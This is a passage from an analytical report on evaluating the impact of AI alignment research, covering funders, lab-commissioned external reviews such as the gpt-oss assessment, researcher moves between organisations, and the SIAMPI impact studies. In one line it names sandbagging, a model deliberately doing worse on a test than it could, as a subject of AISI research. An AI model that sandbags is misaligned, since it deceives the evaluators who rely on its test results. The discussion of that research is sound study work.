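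| The Alignment Project | £27 million for its first round, 2025–26 | Some of its backers could |
| AI Forge, run by the US agencies DARPA and NSF | About $1.5 million per award in its second cycle | Parts of the US government could |
| Joint call on the safety of interacting AI systems, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Google DeepMind could; most of the other funders could not |

Manifund counts more of Coefficient Giving's grants than the table does, and puts the funder's 2025 total at $409 million, about 72% of the money from all the funders Manifund lists for that year. Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 is about 54%. Both percentages are rough, because many of the amounts are estimates and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another. Still, SIAMPI's health cases suggest that a funder with such a large share could dominate the choice of research questions, even if it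 never uses the answers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. AISI reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The projects include work by economists on rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford project to make model training more predictable.

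The £27 million isn't an annual budget. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round in summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme that year as unlikely. Not all the money is public, since OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

AI laboratories also give grants through other joint funds, such as the AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Much of the laboratories' other support is computing and access to models. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic provided computing for the Alignment Project at its launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Anthropic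 also gives researchers on its fellowship programme about $15,000 a month for computing. Laboratories rarely publish what they pay individual outside testers, so the total is unknown.

Funding is direct evidence of demand from a user only when the funder could use the results itself. A large grant from Coefficient Giving shows that an informed outsider expects the work to matter, but not that any laboratory wants it. AISI tests models itself, so its decision to fund a new testing method is better evidence of demand.

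Even a laboratory's money can be weak evidence that it intends to use the research it funds. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI writes that its grant to the Alignment Project does not influence which projects receive money, and that it wants to support ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. The grant therefore shows that OpenAI wants more alignment research to happen elsewhere, but not that it intends to use any of the 60 projects. Keeping a laboratory out of the selection protects the researchers' independence, but it also makes the grant weak evidence of which projects the laboratory wants. A contract for a particular piece of work is stronger evidence of what it wants.

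### A review for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company commissioned such work before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. To learn whether someone could retrain the model to be highly capable of helping with biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI's staff tried to make it as dangerous as they could, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. They then asked outside assessors to review their methods and results. Like SecureBio's tests, this work concerned misuse rather than alignment.

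OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some decline, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. It doesn't disclose the amount for the gpt-oss review or who accepted payment. Over several weeks, it also gave that review's assessors records of its test runs and details of its fine-tuning method, which they could not have obtained elsewhere.

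OpenAI chose the question that the assessors considered. It asked them to review its experiments instead of running their own, because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat the experiments. This is a reasonable explanation, but the request meant that the assessors were judging how well OpenAI had answered its own question. A group free to choose might have asked whether OpenAI should release the weights at all.

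OpenAI requires its assessors to sign confidentiality agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. According to excerpts it has released from its contracts for pre-release testing, an assessor can publish non-commercial research based on the work only after OpenAI approves it in writing. The contract terms are also confidential, so an assessor might need permission to tell an evaluator what OpenAI had paid. The excerpts are illustrative, and the agreements for the gpt-oss review may have differed.

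The assessors' feedback led OpenAI to change its final fine-tuning process. OpenAI recorded in its paper and system card which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

The review was clearly productive, since OpenAI tried to use the advice and changed its method. The record of rejected recommendations is especially useful, because stakeholders seldom explain why they didn't use a recommendation. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI and concerns how it estimated the danger, so it doesn't show that the review affected the decision to release the model. An evaluator would reach the same verdict whether or not the assessors were paid, because payment adds almost nothing to this evidence.

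### Does funding buy influence?

A laboratory can influence the groups it funds without demanding favourable results. It can fund only the questions it finds useful. Researchers who hope for another contract may also soften a criticism or drop an unwelcome proposal before anyone sees it. The evaluator will then find no refusal in the files.

OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results addresses direct payment for favourable findings, but testers still have an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it decides whom to invite next time. OpenAI's right to approve publications may matter more. OpenAI says it uses its reviews to protect confidential information and check accuracy, and several testers have published reports after such a review. Published reports don't show what a tester removed, so an evaluator should ask to compare the draft with the final version.

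Some groups refuse laboratories' money but still need their models. Donations fund METR, but AI companies have given it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use. METR discloses any conflicts of interest that it has been unable to mitigate in its assessments of companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledges that METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives". METR is open to donations from individual laboratory employees, but excludes senior decision-makers and keeps such donations below half of its funding. These limits reduce its financial dependence on laboratories, but it still relies on them for access to unreleased models.

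Funders have adopted safeguards too. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in firms affected by the policy work it supports. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving announced this arrangement in October 2026.

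Researchers who are independent of laboratories still depend on their funders. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable. A funder may have good reasons for such a decision, but other grantees will notice it. Barker and colleagues recommend openness about funding, checks and balances, and involving stakeholders with different interests. Having several funders also helps, because a group can then continue if it loses one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. These funders may still share many views about which research matters.

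Researchers can also influence funders. In 2026, the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund formed a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on disputed grants. FAR.AI is one of the four they have named. The panel's opinions are not binding, but a group that receives money from a fund and also advises it on other grants may help shape the field. ZonMw has a similar concern about researchers having too much say over the agenda.

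### Recording influence in both directions

An evaluator who records only how a funder used the research will miss how the funder changed it. The evaluator can avoid this by recording changes in the funder and changes in the research separately, with the evidence for each.

Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), applicants first described their problem in up to 500 words. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks developing a full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned to help them. An evaluator with both documents could see what had changed and ask the applicant why, including whether the sponsor had spotted a flaw in an experiment or steered the project towards something AISI wanted.

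The guidance has safeguards against undue influence, but they are incomplete. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment. But each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, and assessors considered how well the research matched the needs of industry or regulators. An evaluator should ask which funders scored a project and whether their scores changed the decision.

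Laboratories can also influence how outsiders work without paying for a particular study. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks outside groups that measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. The request is reasonable because a model may perform worse with simpler tools than it would for an ordinary user, but it also gives OpenAI some say over how outsiders measure its products.

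| Who influenced whom | What changed or might have changed | What an evaluator should check |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors influenced OpenAI | OpenAI revised its fine-tuning method for gpt-oss | The recommendations, and any earlier plan to make the same changes |
| OpenAI influenced the assessors | They reviewed OpenAI's experiments instead of running their own | What they would have studied with a free choice |
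| AISI influenced applicants | They developed their proposals with a sponsor | The first and final versions of each proposal |
| OpenAI influenced outside testers | They may have added a baseline test with Codex | Their methods before and after OpenAI's request |

For each funder, the evaluator should also record its share of the group's income and any free access to models it provides. A £50,000 contract means little to a large university but could keep a two-person group going. If the group would have to stop work without one laboratory's models, the evaluator should record that too, even if no money changed hands.

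Some of this information will be unavailable. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that assigns information about funding and relationships with laboratories to one of six levels of confidentiality. Such policies help outside groups gain access to sensitive material, but they can hide the payments and promises an evaluator most needs to see. Where a group can't disclose its terms, the evaluator should record them as confidential and ask whether the group can at least reveal who chose the research question and who could block publication.

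## Researchers who change employers

A laboratory can gain an outside group's knowledge by funding the group or by hiring its members. Alignment researchers often change employers, permanently or temporarily, and take their knowledge with them. For example, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. SIAMPI's three kinds of interaction do not describe these moves well.

All three kinds of productive interaction are between a researcher and a stakeholder. Suppose a laboratory hires the inventor of a method for detecting deception, and she explains the method to an engineer there. Before she was hired, this would have been a direct interaction between an outside researcher and a stakeholder, but now it is a conversation between colleagues. If she then runs the method on the laboratory's models herself, she is both the researcher and the stakeholder, and passes the effort test by using her own work.

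Indirect and financial interactions are no better for tracking her influence. She may write code that spreads her method through the laboratory, but only her colleagues will see it. Her salary is a payment from a user to a researcher, but it pays for future work, so it is weak evidence of the value of her earlier research. An evaluator who applied the definitions strictly would record that her contact with the laboratory ended the day she joined, when her influence may have been about to grow.

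Hiring her doesn't pass the effort test by itself, because the laboratory may have wanted a good programmer rather than her method. The evaluator has to ask what the job was for and whether anyone at the laboratory then tried the method.

### The forensic-software case

SIAMPI's cases already included researchers who changed employers. The Dutch professor who joined a software company's scientific board in 2009 had worked for the company a decade earlier. *Understanding societal impact through productive interactions* (De Jong, Barker and colleagues, 2015) divides this history into four phases.

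In the 1990s the professor helped develop a standard language for ontologies on the web. An ontology here is a formal description of the concepts in a subject and how they relate, which lets software process the content of a document instead of just displaying it. The work produced one of the most cited papers in its field. A friend and former classmate of the professor founded a company to exploit the work.

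Between 1998 and 2001 the professor took part-time leave from his university to work with the company. His main task was to demonstrate possible uses for the technology. He wrote conference papers with the company's employees and signed an agreement that gave the company all the intellectual property. The company hired its engineers from a polytechnic where the owner had once worked.

From 2001 to 2005 the company tried the technology out in the building industry, in education and elsewhere. It also joined EU-funded projects with large telecoms and insurance firms, while the owner paid for the development. The professor now only advised from outside, but his research group supplied the company with employees and interns, who gave him another link to it.

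The company spent 2006 to 2008 reducing the tool to its essentials, and sought outside advice on licensing and investment. In 2009, after about ten years of development, it launched a product that searches large collections of e-mails and files for evidence of crime and fraud. A joint venture with a software vendor built a worldwide sales organisation within nine months. International accountancy firms and police departments in the Netherlands, China and the United States bought the product.

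The professor's leave, the graduates' jobs and the internships all brought knowledge into the company, but they fit awkwardly into the classification. In their summary table, de Jong and colleagues list the professor's changing roles and the hiring of employees with additional skills as direct interactions, but they put interns and graduates under indirect interactions, next to scientific papers. A graduate carries knowledge, as a paper does, but she can also answer questions and notice that a method doesn't suit the problem.

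De Jong and colleagues also think the professor stayed committed because the owner was his friend and many employees were his former students. They cite a 2004 study by Fiona Murray, which found that companies benefited when academic inventors stayed involved after the invention. But they don't trace any feature of the product to a particular graduate, so it is hard to judge how much the hires mattered. The company might have done as well with equally skilled people from another university.

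### Mobility in the Spanish cases

A 2022 reanalysis of SIAMPI's Spanish material identified three ways that researchers and users had first become linked. The first is mobility, where a person moves between research and practice. The second is predilection, where someone wants to play a role in the other sphere, as an activist researcher does. The third is circumstance. For instance, in 1985 a Spanish law began to require archaeological assessments before public works, which created an industry of companies that needed archaeologists' advice.

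In two of the five cases, the link came from people changing employers. The group that recovered early Spanish music worked with the head of a small record company, who had got to know them during his doctorate. When Madrid's regional government wanted an album for the 400th anniversary of *Don Quixote*, he had very little time to make it. He met the deadline because the researchers already knew the novel and the music of its period well.

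In the other case, a professor of baroque theatre had directed the classical theatre festival at Almagro. The experience persuaded him to study staging and performance as well as texts. In 2004 Spain's National Classical Theatre Company appointed a director who liked this approach, and the two worked together for several years on performing old plays more faithfully. An evaluator who looked only for the university's influence on others would have missed that directing the festival had changed the professor's research before that research changed how the company performed.

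In both cases the benefit came well after the move, through an acquaintance or a change of outlook. An assessment a year after the move might have found no benefit. The five cases can't show how often moves lead to benefits, because the investigators chose them from twelve groups for having a clear productive interaction.

### What people carry

Research on scientists' careers suggests that the knowledge they take to a new employer is often general. For *The economic effects of basic research* (2003), Christian Zellner surveyed scientists who had left Germany's Max Planck Society for jobs in industry. They relied less on specific findings from their old field than on broader abilities, such as analysing complex problems.

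Barry Bozeman and colleagues use the term "scientific and technical human capital" for what a scientist brings to a job, including formal knowledge, practical skill and professional contacts. James Dietz and Bozeman tested the idea in 2005 by coding the CVs of about 1,200 researchers at American university research centres and matching them with patent records. Researchers with more experience in industry tended to have more patents. This correlation may not be causal, since people who like inventing things may also be more likely to take industrial jobs.

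If the same holds in alignment research, an evaluator who searches a laboratory's code for a new employee's published method will miss much of what the employee brought. The employee may have saved her colleagues three months by telling them that an experiment doesn't work, or known whom to ask about a strange result. But general skills are harder than a method to credit to a particular piece of research. If she learned to design careful experiments during a doctorate in physics, the evaluator can't credit that skill to her later alignment project. It helps to ask about methods, skills and contacts separately, and where each came from.

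### Where alignment trainees go

Training programmes publish the most systematic data on careers in alignment. MATS is an independent fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021. The Anthropic Fellows Program is a full-time, four-month placement with Anthropic mentors. Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 people, but more than 200 have taken part in the program since early 2025.

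| Figures | People covered | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes, a 46% response rate | 49% in alignment jobs or internships, 29% in independent alignment research, 1.4% working to make AI more capable |
| MATS announcement, 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security; 10% had co-founded active AI safety start-ups |
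| MATS website, 2026 | All alumni | 75% in AI alignment, transparency and security |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | Fellows from past cohorts | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety |

The 2024 figures are uncertain because many alumni did not respond. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all. About 56 respondents were doing alignment work, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 alumni were, to 90%, if all of them were. The respondents' figure of 78% is probably somewhat high, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

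A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound. The survey also doesn't show how many alumni work at AI laboratories. In one cohort of 18 respondents, MATS counts 94% as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier laboratory, so the two categories must overlap.

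Even an accurate figure for employment at laboratories would combine very different jobs. An alumnus may test models for deception or make them more capable, and some do both. Only one respondent reported capabilities work in 2024, but MATS later disclosed two more who had answered after the cut-off, so that count is slightly low.

Career data show that people have moved, but not that anyone used what they knew. Anthropic gives an example of such use, in which a fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks by blocking a whole class of attacks after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes this work as a key component of its safeguards for deploying models under its ASL-3 security standard, which is routine use rather than a trial. However, the description comes from a page that recruits new fellows, and an evaluator would want to see what safeguards Anthropic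 had planned before the fellow arrived.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Jan Leike's career shows that even a famous change of employer can establish little. He worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind and later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In May 2024 he resigned, saying publicly that OpenAI had let safety take second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar research and went on to lead its Alignment Science team.

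Leike clearly brought expertise to Anthropic and gained authority there, but what Anthropic did differently because of him is much less clear. Anthropic was already studying how to supervise very capable models when he arrived, so an evaluator can't treat its later papers on the subject as an effect of his arrival. Anthropic has also used an endorsement from him to advertise its fellowship, but this doesn't show that he started it. Colleagues who were there before him could provide better evidence by saying which projects he began, stopped or redirected.

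His role may also have changed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, September 2026) described Evan Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment science lead. A record of a move should therefore date each position, or it may credit someone with a successor's decisions.

OpenAI's loss is just as hard to measure. It broke up the Superalignment team within days of the resignation, so it lost far more than one researcher. But Leike left because he thought the company was already neglecting this work, and the team might have shrunk even if he had stayed. The same difficulty arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company was also merging safety with research under a new vice president. If its safety work later got better or worse,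 an evaluator would struggle to separate the effect of the departure from that of the merger.

A company can also lose several researchers over time. Several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic by then, according to *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026). A company can usually replace one experienced researcher, but may find it harder to replace several who knew each other's ways of working.

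### Into a government institute

Joseph Bloom was a MATS fellow and became Head of Model Transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Before that he wrote SAE Lens and maintained TransformerLens, two open-source packages that researchers use to study what happens inside language models. His team at AISI has published research on detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

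AISI could have downloaded both packages anyway, but by hiring him it gained someone who knew their limits, could train colleagues and could decide what to study next. The move may also have brought his work closer to the laboratories, because AISI tests some of their models before release. To find out, an evaluator could ask whether AISI has used his team's methods in those tests and whether a laboratory changed anything as a result.

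His move probably did less harm to the field than Leike's did to OpenAI. Other people can maintain open-source software, although a project may slow down when it loses someone who knows it well. A researcher who leaves a laboratory can't keep contributing to its private projects.

### What a record of a move should hold

An evaluator can describe most moves by recording the knowledge the person brought, the powers they gained, any decision that changed, and what the former employer lost. The table lists these for Leike and Bloom.

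| Entry | Leike at Anthropic | Bloom at AISI | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge carried | Experience of training models from human feedback and of supervising very capable ones | Skill in studying the inside of models | Which parts the new colleagues lacked |
| New powers | Led an alignment team | Leads the model transparency team | Dates, budget, access to models and say over releases |
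| Decision changed | Not established | Not established | Plans from before and after the move |
| Loss to the former employer | OpenAI broke up his old team | Open-source projects lost a maintainer | Who took over, and which work stopped |

It is best to start the record before anyone knows how the move will turn out. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is a good example, because Joe Carlsmith wrote it two weeks before starting his new job. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, and came to lead a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, such as how soon transformative AI might arrive. He wrote that at Anthropic he would help design the character of its model Claude and the "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave.

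Carlsmith wrote this in advance, so later success could not have influenced his account of the job's purpose. He showed the post to both employers before publishing it, which may have made it more tactful, though he says he spoke only for himself. An evaluator could compare versions of the constitution from before and after he joined, and ask the other contributors which passages came from him.

The evaluator should also separate research done before the move from research done afterwards. If a laboratory uses a method that its new employee published at a university, the university's research had an impact, but a different method that she invents a year later is the laboratory's own research. Unfinished ideas fall in between. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a doctoral project at Imperial College. If a laboratory later hires him to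 develop it, MATS, Imperial and the laboratory will all have contributed.

People can also influence the employer they leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. A reply isn't a change in behaviour, but if Anthropic later revised one of its policies, an evaluator should ask whether the resignation contributed.

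### What ten hires add

Suppose ten graduates of a training programme get alignment jobs at a laboratory. Without the programme, the laboratory would have filled seven of the jobs with equally able people and left the other three empty. The programme has therefore added three researchers to the laboratory, although it can truthfully report that ten of its graduates were hired.

The effect on the whole field may be different. Suppose one of the three additional hires would otherwise have stayed at an alignment non-profit, which now can't replace her, while the other nine graduates would have worked outside the field. Suppose also that two of the seven people who missed out take alignment jobs elsewhere that would otherwise have stayed empty.

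| Step | Change | Researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates hired by the laboratory | +10 | 10 |
| Jobs that equally able people would have filled | −7 | 3 |
| Graduate whom the non-profit can't replace | −1 | 2 |
| Runners-up who fill empty alignment jobs elsewhere | +2 | 4 |

The laboratory gains three researchers and the field gains four. These numbers are invented, but small changes to them affect the result. If the laboratory could have filled nine of the ten jobs, it would have gained only one researcher. The example also makes the strong assumption that the seven graduates and the people they displaced are equally able. If the graduates were each 10% more productive, they would add another 0.7 of a researcher.

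The share of hires who are replaceable is hard to determine. Competition for training places suggests that many fellows are replaceable within the programme, in that someone nearly as good would probably have taken their place if they had never applied. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. Around 600 of them reached the final stage on the largest track, and MATS made about 120 offers. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, has written that many of the applicants it rejected in an earlier period were very proficient researchers or engineers.

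The programme itself may be much harder to replace. Kidd argues that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their e-mails, and organisations would struggle to grow even with more money. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and agrees that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

Alumni's estimates of whether they would have published without MATS are of limited help. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, which combines a weak claim with a strong one. The 2025 survey is more useful because it asked how MATS had helped. Alumni mentioned increased skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Skills can make the whole field more productive, but a better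 CV or reference may only help one candidate get a job ahead of another, unless it also helps employers spot able people they would have overlooked.

Employers know more about whom else they could have hired. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed and what limited their hiring. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, so it gives no percentages. Similar interviews could ask whom the employer would have hired instead, and whether the job would have stayed empty. Answers would be most reliable soon after a hiring round, since managers forget candidates they never worked with.

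MATS could also use its waiting list to estimate how the programme affects careers. Its mentors rank applicants, offer places to those at the top and put others on the list. The lowest-ranked applicants who got in are probably similar to the highest-ranked applicants who didn't. If MATS traced both groups two years later, most of the difference between their careers would be due to the programme. One cohort would include too few people near the cut-off, but MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 and could combine several.

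### Who gets the credit

Several organisations can fairly claim to have helped the same researcher. Nina Panickssery spent the summer of 2023 at MATS, with Hubinger as her mentor, and published an award-winning paper on steering a language model by changing its internal activity. She then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. If MATS and Anthropic each reported her as one researcher added to the field, a funder who summed their reports would count her twice.

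Describing what each organisation contributed is more useful than dividing the credit into percentages. For example, one organisation may have taught a researcher a method and another given her the models to try it on. If she needed both her training and her job to achieve a result, taking away either would have prevented it. By the counterfactual test, the trainer and the employer are therefore each responsible for all of it, and their shares sum to 200%. When a funder needs a total for the field, it should count each person once, regardless of who claims them.

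The trainer's claim to credit weakens with each step after the training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the founders got to know and trust one another there. He is well placed to judge, and this is good evidence that MATS contributed to Apollo's founding. It would be a stretch to credit MATS with Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 as well, because the warning depended on two more years of work by Apollo and on Anthropic's decision to let it test the model.

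Hubinger also mentored Hobbhahn at MATS, which lists Hubinger as an Anthropic researcher. Such ties are common in a small field and can help an outside tester understand the company it tests. An evaluator should still record them, because a reader may give less weight to a favourable finding about a former mentor's employer.

A careless evaluation could harm the researchers' former group the most. If three of its best people join a laboratory, the group publishes less, and some of its contacts with that laboratory become private conversations among the laboratory's staff. Its record of productive interactions then shrinks, even though its influence may have grown. But crediting the group with everything its former members achieve would soon exaggerate its influence. A sensible rule is to credit the group when a former member's new employer uses a method, finding or skill that the evaluator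 can trace to the group's work, and to list the other moves without claiming an impact.

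## Whether interactions predict impact, and what happens when they are counted

Interactions leave evidence within a few years of the research, while impact may take decades. An evaluator can use interactions as a stand-in for the impact of recent work, but only if projects with interactions are more likely to have an impact later. Researchers have looked for this link in case studies, a survey and a collection of success stories. None of these followed a set of projects from the start to see which succeeded.

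SIAMPI concluded that productive interactions don't guarantee social impact and aren't necessary for it either (Barker and colleagues call them "not a sine qua non"). In the ICT cases, impact could depend on a company deciding to sell a product or a government deciding to make a rule, and the people deciding might have had little to do with the project. In the EU's ICT projects, local governments changed their priorities, the technology advanced and the researchers had to think about their next project.

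Interactions could still predict impact, just as smoking predicts lung cancer even though most smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. In the health cases, Barker and colleagues found that longer and more intense contact with stakeholders was associated with greater "prospected" impact, meaning the impact that people expected. But people who have worked with researchers for years may expect more impact from the research whether or not it occurs.

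### Four ICT projects

De Jong and colleagues compared four of SIAMPI's ICT projects, which they chose partly because some had achieved an impact and others hadn't yet. Three came from one Dutch computer science department. The fourth was the Ambient Kitchen in Newcastle, where sensors in the floor, cupboards and kettles tracked how people used food and utensils.

| Project | Kind of research | Who had to adopt the result | Researchers' help after the research | Result at the time of the study |
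|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic software | Basic | One spin-off company, then its customers | Advised the company for about ten years | A product on sale in several countries |
| Medical imaging | Basic | Doctors at one medical centre | Helped to adapt the software, mostly by e-mail | Much faster analysis, in wide use at the centre |
| Medical protocol | Basic | The medical profession | No effort to promote the method | Little uptake |
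| Ambient Kitchen | Applied | Charities, companies, the city council and older people | Project still running | Full impact not yet realised |

The medical-protocol project is the most informative of the four, because the researchers worked closely with a stakeholder and still had little impact. The lead researcher told the interviewers that his best recent paper came from this project. Medical researchers had thought medical knowledge was too complicated to represent in formal logic, and logicians had thought it was too imprecise. The European Commission funded the work through a scheme for speculative research on future technologies. After a few years, an international team succeeded in formally representing a protocol for treating breast cancer.

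The researchers met staff of the health-care quality institute face to face, and the project led the institute to conclude that its procedures needed improving. An evaluator checking at this point would have found close contact and a user who valued the result.

Medical practice hardly changed. According to the lead researcher, the improvement in quality would not have been worth the method's cost. Doctors also lacked the necessary skills and suitable routines, which De Jong and colleagues describe as a lack of "absorptive capacity", the ability of an organisation or profession to take up new knowledge. The researchers knew from the start that the project wouldn't produce a marketable tool, so they never made an intellectual property agreement. The lead researcher didn't see promoting the method as his job, and said that he "did not become a scientist to do those things".

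He did use what he had learned in a new project, which aimed to combine treatment protocols with patients' health records. If that project eventually helps patients, the earlier one will have contributed. An evaluator who predicted impact from the close contact would have been wrong when de Jong and colleagues published, but might later turn out to be right.

The other two basic projects, forensics and imaging, may have done better than the protocol project because they had continued help after the research, a simpler route to users, or both. Four projects aren't enough to separate these explanations, since the forensic and imaging projects had both advantages and the protocol project had neither. The Ambient Kitchen had sustained effort and a complicated set of stakeholders, so it would have been the useful comparison, but it was still running.

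The comparison also shows why it is unfair to judge basic research by its contact with end users. Basic researchers often don't know who might use their results, so knowledge passes along a chain in which each stakeholder becomes the researcher at the next link. In the imaging project, the computer scientists' first stakeholder was a researcher in medical informatics. Applied projects can include their users from the start, an arrangement de Jong and colleagues compare to a beehive.

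They place ICT in the same class of fields as artificial intelligence. The sociologist Richard Whitley called fields with varied audiences and standardised methods "professional adhocracies". Social science also has many audiences but its methods are less standardised, while chemistry has standardised methods but fewer audiences. This makes the ICT projects a better guide to alignment research than SIAMPI's humanities cases. The resemblance is limited, because a few AI laboratories are the main users of alignment research and its methods are still changing quickly.

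De Jong and colleagues warn that they "cannot generalize" from four examples, but elsewhere in the same article they conclude that process indicators help evaluators anticipate future impacts. The warning is better supported than the conclusion, because they mostly looked back from results they already knew and so never had to make a prediction. They also cited other studies in support of the conclusion, including a quantitative study of climate research that de Jong was still preparing.

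### The climate survey

De Jong, Wardenaar and Horlings (2015), in *Exploring the promises of transdisciplinary research*, examined many more projects. In transdisciplinary research, researchers and outside users work together on a practical problem. The survey covered two Dutch programmes on adapting to climate change: Climate changes Spatial Planning (2004 to 2011, €80 million) and Knowledge for Climate (2008 to 2014, €100 million). In January 2013, De Jong and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,382 scientists on 316 projects and received 440 full or partial replies, which gave them at least some data on 178 projects.

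They measured users' involvement in five ways:

- **Formal membership:** the share of a project's members who worked for organisations outside research, according to the programmes' database.
- **Informal involvement:** how many of 22 types of outside organisation took part without being members.
- **Role:** how far users shared in choosing the questions, designing the research, carrying it out and spreading the results.
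- **Influence:** how far contact with users changed the research or improved the scientists' understanding of what users needed.
- **Variety of outputs:** how many of 13 kinds of non-academic output, such as lectures, advice and decision tools, the project used to reach users.

The scientists also rated, from 1 to 10, how far their results had served each of four purposes: public debate, investment decisions, political support for adaptation, and measures put into practice. The average of these ratings was the project's score for overall societal impact. A separate outcome was the number of types of organisation with which the project had created or improved contacts.

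The investigators then used regression, which estimates how each measure relates to an outcome when the others stay the same. In the table, a coefficient of 0.40 means a project one standard deviation higher on that measure had an outcome 0.40 standard deviations higher. A dash means their procedure dropped the measure because it added too little to the regression.

| Outcome | Formal membership | Informal involvement | Role | Influence | Variety of outputs | Projects | Variation explained |
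|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall societal impact | −0.24 | 0.34 | 0.45 | – | – | 54 | 27% |
| Public debate | – | 0.38 | – | 0.29 | 0.44 | 47 | 49% |
| Investment decisions | – | – | 0.28 | – | 0.32 | 45 | 24% |
| Political support | – | – | 0.26 | – | 0.39 | 42 | 29% |
| Measures put into practice | −0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – | – | 39 | 41% |
| New contacts | – | 0.31 | – | – | 0.46 | 59 | 39% |
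| Improved contacts | – | 0.22 | – | – | 0.46 | 59 | 32% |

De Jong and colleagues conclude that projects achieved benefits through informal involvement and varied outputs, and much less by giving users a prominent role or influence. The link with informal involvement is moderate, in that a project that informally involved about three more types of organisation scored roughly 0.8 points higher on the ten-point scale for overall impact. The researchers advise funders to reconsider their emphasis on formal involvement.

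Their figures only partly support this conclusion. Informal involvement and varied outputs best predict public debate and contacts, but users' role has the largest coefficient for overall impact and for measures put into practice, the outcome closest to changed behaviour. Simple correlations with overall impact show a similar pattern: 0.50 for influence, 0.48 for role, 0.38 for informal involvement and 0.31 for variety of outputs.

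Formal membership is the one measure that clearly didn't help. The advice to funders is therefore sound, but the evidence doesn't show that users should have less say in the research. The survey's investigators looked up some of the official participants from outside organisations on LinkedIn and found that a fair number were secretaries, which suggests why membership is a poor guide.

The reported scores for users' role also don't fit their scale. The scale runs from 1 to 5, but the table of basic statistics gives a maximum of 75 and an average of 7.2. Influence has the same problem, with a scale from 1 to 10 and a maximum of 44.2. The results stand if the mistake is only in that table, but the coefficients for role are unreliable if the wrong scores went into the regression.

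The 53 projects that the programmes had labelled transdisciplinary had a median overall impact of 6.0, compared with 5.4 for the academic projects, a difference that could be due to chance. The academic projects also had to involve users, and their informal involvement was about the same as in the transdisciplinary projects. A funder who relied on the labels would have learned little about how the projects worked or what they achieved.

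The survey is weak evidence that interactions *predict* impact, because the same scientists reported both at the same time. A scientist who is proud of a project may rate it highly on everything. Users may also have joined informally because a project was already going well. New and improved contacts are themselves interactions, so their correlation with other interactions is not evidence of impact. Each regression used at most 59 projects and kept only the measures that did best, which tends to make those measures look more reliable than they are.

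### Twelve pathways from sixty successes

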